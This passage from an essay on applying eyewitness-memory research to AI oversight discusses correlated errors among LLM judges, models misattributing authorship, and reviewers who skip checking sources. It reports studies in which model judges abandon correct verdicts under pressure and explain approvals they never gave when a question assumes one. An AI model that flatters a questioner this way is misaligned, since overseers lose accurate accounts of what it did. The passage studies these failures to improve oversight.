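Using different models helps, but less than it would if their errors were independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine LLM judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and all nine were wrong on 5.1 percent of the items. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that its ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. The benefit of choosing models from different companies is less clear. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors, and so do more accurate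 models. But Fortuna and Bertalanič found no clear difference between models of the same family and others.

Human witnesses can also make the same mistake if they all stood in bad light or read the same newspaper report, but police can often look for someone who stood elsewhere and hasn't read the report. Every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, so an overseer should check its answers against a different kind of evidence, such as the result of running the code or the opinion of someone who knows the subject.

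### Agreement without a failure of memory

Companies train models to be helpful, and a helpful assistant usually accepts what the user tells it. Wu uses this to explain why model judges gave up their verdicts under pressure, even though they could correct a calm misstatement of them. If a developer asks a model "Why did you approve this?" about something it did not approve, and the model explains its approval, it may have misread the log, or it may have read the log correctly and gone along with the question.

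Witnesses also go along with what a question assumes, but it is easier to tell compliance from error in a model. The developer can restart the conversation, ask neutrally what the log shows, and request that the model quote the entry. A model that quotes "reject" when asked neutrally, but defends an approval when the question assumes one, is complying. If it misquotes the entry, it has misread it.

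Training models to resist pushback would not solve the whole problem. Users are often right, and a model that always favored its log over a user's correction would keep a forged entry even when the user pointed out the forgery. Wu argues that failing to notice a false claim and giving in to pressure are separate problems that need separate remedies.

### Mistaken authorship without a past experience

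In the standard misinformation experiment, a witness sees one thing, reads another, and confuses the two. A model can claim a reply that someone else wrote even though it may have no earlier experience to confuse with it. It can also disown its own work, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with most of its successful bug fixes in Wang and colleagues' study. To decide whether it wrote a text, a model may judge whether the text resembles what it would write, or it may rely partly on activations from before the text, as Lindsey found with planted words.

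People can remember things that never happened, such as getting lost in a shopping mall. They can build these memories from real experiences of shops, parents and being frightened, and may still believe them a year later. By contrast, a model's mistake about who wrote something usually disappears when the conversation ends, unless a person or the model copies it into stored notes.

A model's statement that it wrote something is closer to a handwriting expert's opinion than to testimony. Before relying on such a statement, an overseer should find out how often the model mistakes other people's text for its own and how often it fails to recognise text it wrote. The test texts need to be of the same kind as the disputed one, because a model that recognises its own code may not recognise its own chat replies.

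### The dispute over "false memory"

A language model that reads an altered log is in much the same position as a woman who reads a forged entry in her old diary. If she believes the entry when it says she had eggs for breakfast, she has a false belief, but few people would call it a false memory, because she read it rather than remembered it. This is a good reason to avoid the term for models.

Some philosophers hold that people can remember only what they were previously aware of. Openshaw, in *(In defence of) preservationism and the previous awareness condition*, argues that rival theories of remembering largely explain different things. Some explain the mental process, some explain what connects a memory to a particular past event, and some explain what makes remembering successful. On this view, a model might have a process that works like remembering without meeting the conditions for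 a memory of a particular event.

*Confabulating instead of hallucinating in ChatGPT and generative AI errors* (2023) argues that language models work with probable relations between words, not memories of facts or events, and recommends calling their errors "confabulation". That description of models fits less well now that agents keep notes about particular events. The term "confabulation" is also problematic because it implies that the speaker is sincere. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory systems for models, uses terms from human psychology as a design vocabulary and warns that these terms are not evidence that human and model memory are equivalent.

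The usual reply to these differences is that only what the system does matters. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) applies the misinformation design to AI agents and evaluates their answers, regardless of how they store information. An agent that reports a planted detail as fact does the same harm to the person relying on it whether or not the agent remembers anything.

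Similar behaviour in witnesses and language models is a good reason to run the same experiments on both, but it doesn't show that the same remedies will work. A model can give the same wrong answer because of a forged log, a bad summary or a tendency to agree with the user, and each cause needs a different fix. Similar behaviour on one test also doesn't guarantee similar behaviour on another. Claude accepted plausible false details much as witnesses do, but it did not make the error people make with word lists.

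Researchers also mean different things by "false memory". Tran, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave*, use it for stored experience that no longer fits a new setting. For example, a self-driving system that practised in the United States may have accurate records of American roads but then have to drive in Britain. They also argue that a model's answers alone often fail to reveal the problem, and they look for it in the model's activations. Because the term has so many meanings, it is clearer to name the fault, for example "altered log" or "faulty summary".

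### Reviewers who can reopen the original

The research on witnesses applies more directly to people who review a model's work than to the model, because reviewers have memories. But they can usually reopen the original and check their memory against it in a minute, which most participants in those experiments could not do.

Many people do not seem to check the sources behind an AI answer. Pew Research Center studied nearly 69,000 searches by 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that Google users who saw an AI summary clicked a link in it in only 1 percent of visits, according to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*, describes a British survey in which one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links. These figures probably understate how often a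 professional reviewer would look, because most searches don't matter enough to check. However, *GhostCite* (2026) surveyed 30 peer reviewers of scientific papers, and 77 percent said they do not check references thoroughly. Eighty percent had never suspected a fake reference in a submission.

People often go back to a source because they are suspicious. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) cites a study of 22 analysts checking AI-generated work, some of whom returned to the original data when they were unsure how the AI had produced a result. A reviewer who sincerely remembers a false detail as coming from the document has no such doubt and may skip the check that would correct the error.

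Organisations can choose at random which claims a reviewer must check against the source. If a summary contains three false claims and the reviewer checks each claim with a probability of one in five, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.8³, or 49 percent. Random checks work as well on errors nobody suspects as on those somebody does, but they cannot find what the summary left out. To find omissions, the reviewer has to read part of the original and look for it in the summary.

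Reopening the source helps less when the doubt is about the reviewer's own earlier decision. A rater can compare both answers again and make a new choice, but like rerunning a model, this shows what the rater tends to prefer, not what they chose last week. People who accept a swapped choice sometimes prefer the swapped option later, and unlike a restarted model, a rater can't be returned to the state they were in before seeing the false record. This is another reason to have raters choose again before anyone shows them the log. If the new choice differs from the logged one, an independent copy of the original entry can show whether the log is wrong or the rater has changed their mind.
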